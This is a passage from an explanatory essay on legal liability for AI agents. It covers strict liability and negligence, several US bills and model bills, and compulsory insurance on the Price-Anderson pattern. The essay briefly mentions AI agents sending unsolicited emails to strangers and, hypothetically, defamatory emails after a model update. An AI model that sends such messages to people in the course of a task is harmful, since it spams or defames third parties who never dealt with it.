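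Strict liability would close much of that gap by removing the need to prove carelessness. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The AI Agent Accountability Act is narrower and makes developers liable only for failing to install reasonable safeguards against hacking.

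The CLAIM Act was a discussion draft (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In mid-October, Congress had not passed any federal AI law on these risks and was in recess until after the November elections, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* in The Straits Times.

Supporters of strict liability mainly argue that developers profit from agents and know more about their weaknesses than anyone else, while a victim may be unable to find out which precautions the developer skipped. A developer who must pay for every accident also has a reason to look for safety measures that no court has required. Opponents reply that strict liability would punish careful companies and discourage useful products. Calo told Axios that, under current law, courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.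 He thinks negligence liability can still encourage better testing, as it has in computer security.

Some proposals cover only a narrow group of victims or harms. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to users, but it wouldn't cover a person who gets an email from somebody else's agent. The bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee this autumn, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make leading developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt deployers and users. Developers who release an open-weight model would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. That might be a reasonable way to pay for a disaster, but it wouldn't cover lesser harms such as false claims in a sales email.

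A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify a product or intentionally misuse it, according to an analysis on Mondaq. That is a sensible rule for an operator who removes a developer's safeguards and then sends spam.

Other legislators would give developers more protection in return for openness. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would shield them from liability for mass deaths or at least $1 billion in property damage if they published safety plans and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains the general idea that companies may reveal more about their practices if others can't use the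 information to sue them. The danger is that victims could go without compensation because a developer had published a plan.

For ordinary unwanted email, the choice between negligence and strict liability makes less difference than the debate suggests. Under strict liability, the 1,999 designers would not have to prove that the software company was careless, but they would still have lost only a dollar each.

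### Compulsory insurance

An operator may not have enough money to pay the damages a court orders. Compulsory insurance would make some money available, as it does for car accidents. The October panel that Keith reports on discussed a version for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. That law requires each nuclear operator to buy private insurance, makes all the operators contribute to a shared fund if one accident costs more than the insurance covers, and caps their total liability.

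The panel's experts warned that AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may have the same weakness. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of a $5,000 claim in a year. It expects about 100 claims costing $500,000, so it needs to charge each operator at least $50. That premium works if the agents fail independently. If the agents all use the same model and an update makes them all send defamatory emails on the same day, the insurer faces 10,000 claims totaling $50 million.

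An insurance requirement would also be harder to enforce on people who run AI agents than on nuclear operators, because a regulator knows where the power stations are, but nobody has a list of people running OpenClaw at home. Those who expect to cause trouble are the least likely to buy insurance. A model provider could ask for proof of insurance before allowing an account to run agents, but operators could avoid the requirement by using an open-weight model.

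Insurance might still reduce unwanted email through its conditions. An insurer could charge less if the software requires approval before an agent writes to a stranger, and refuse to pay if the operator turns that feature off. But it would have little reason to discourage emails that never lead to a claim, which include almost everything the Village's agents sent at Christmas.
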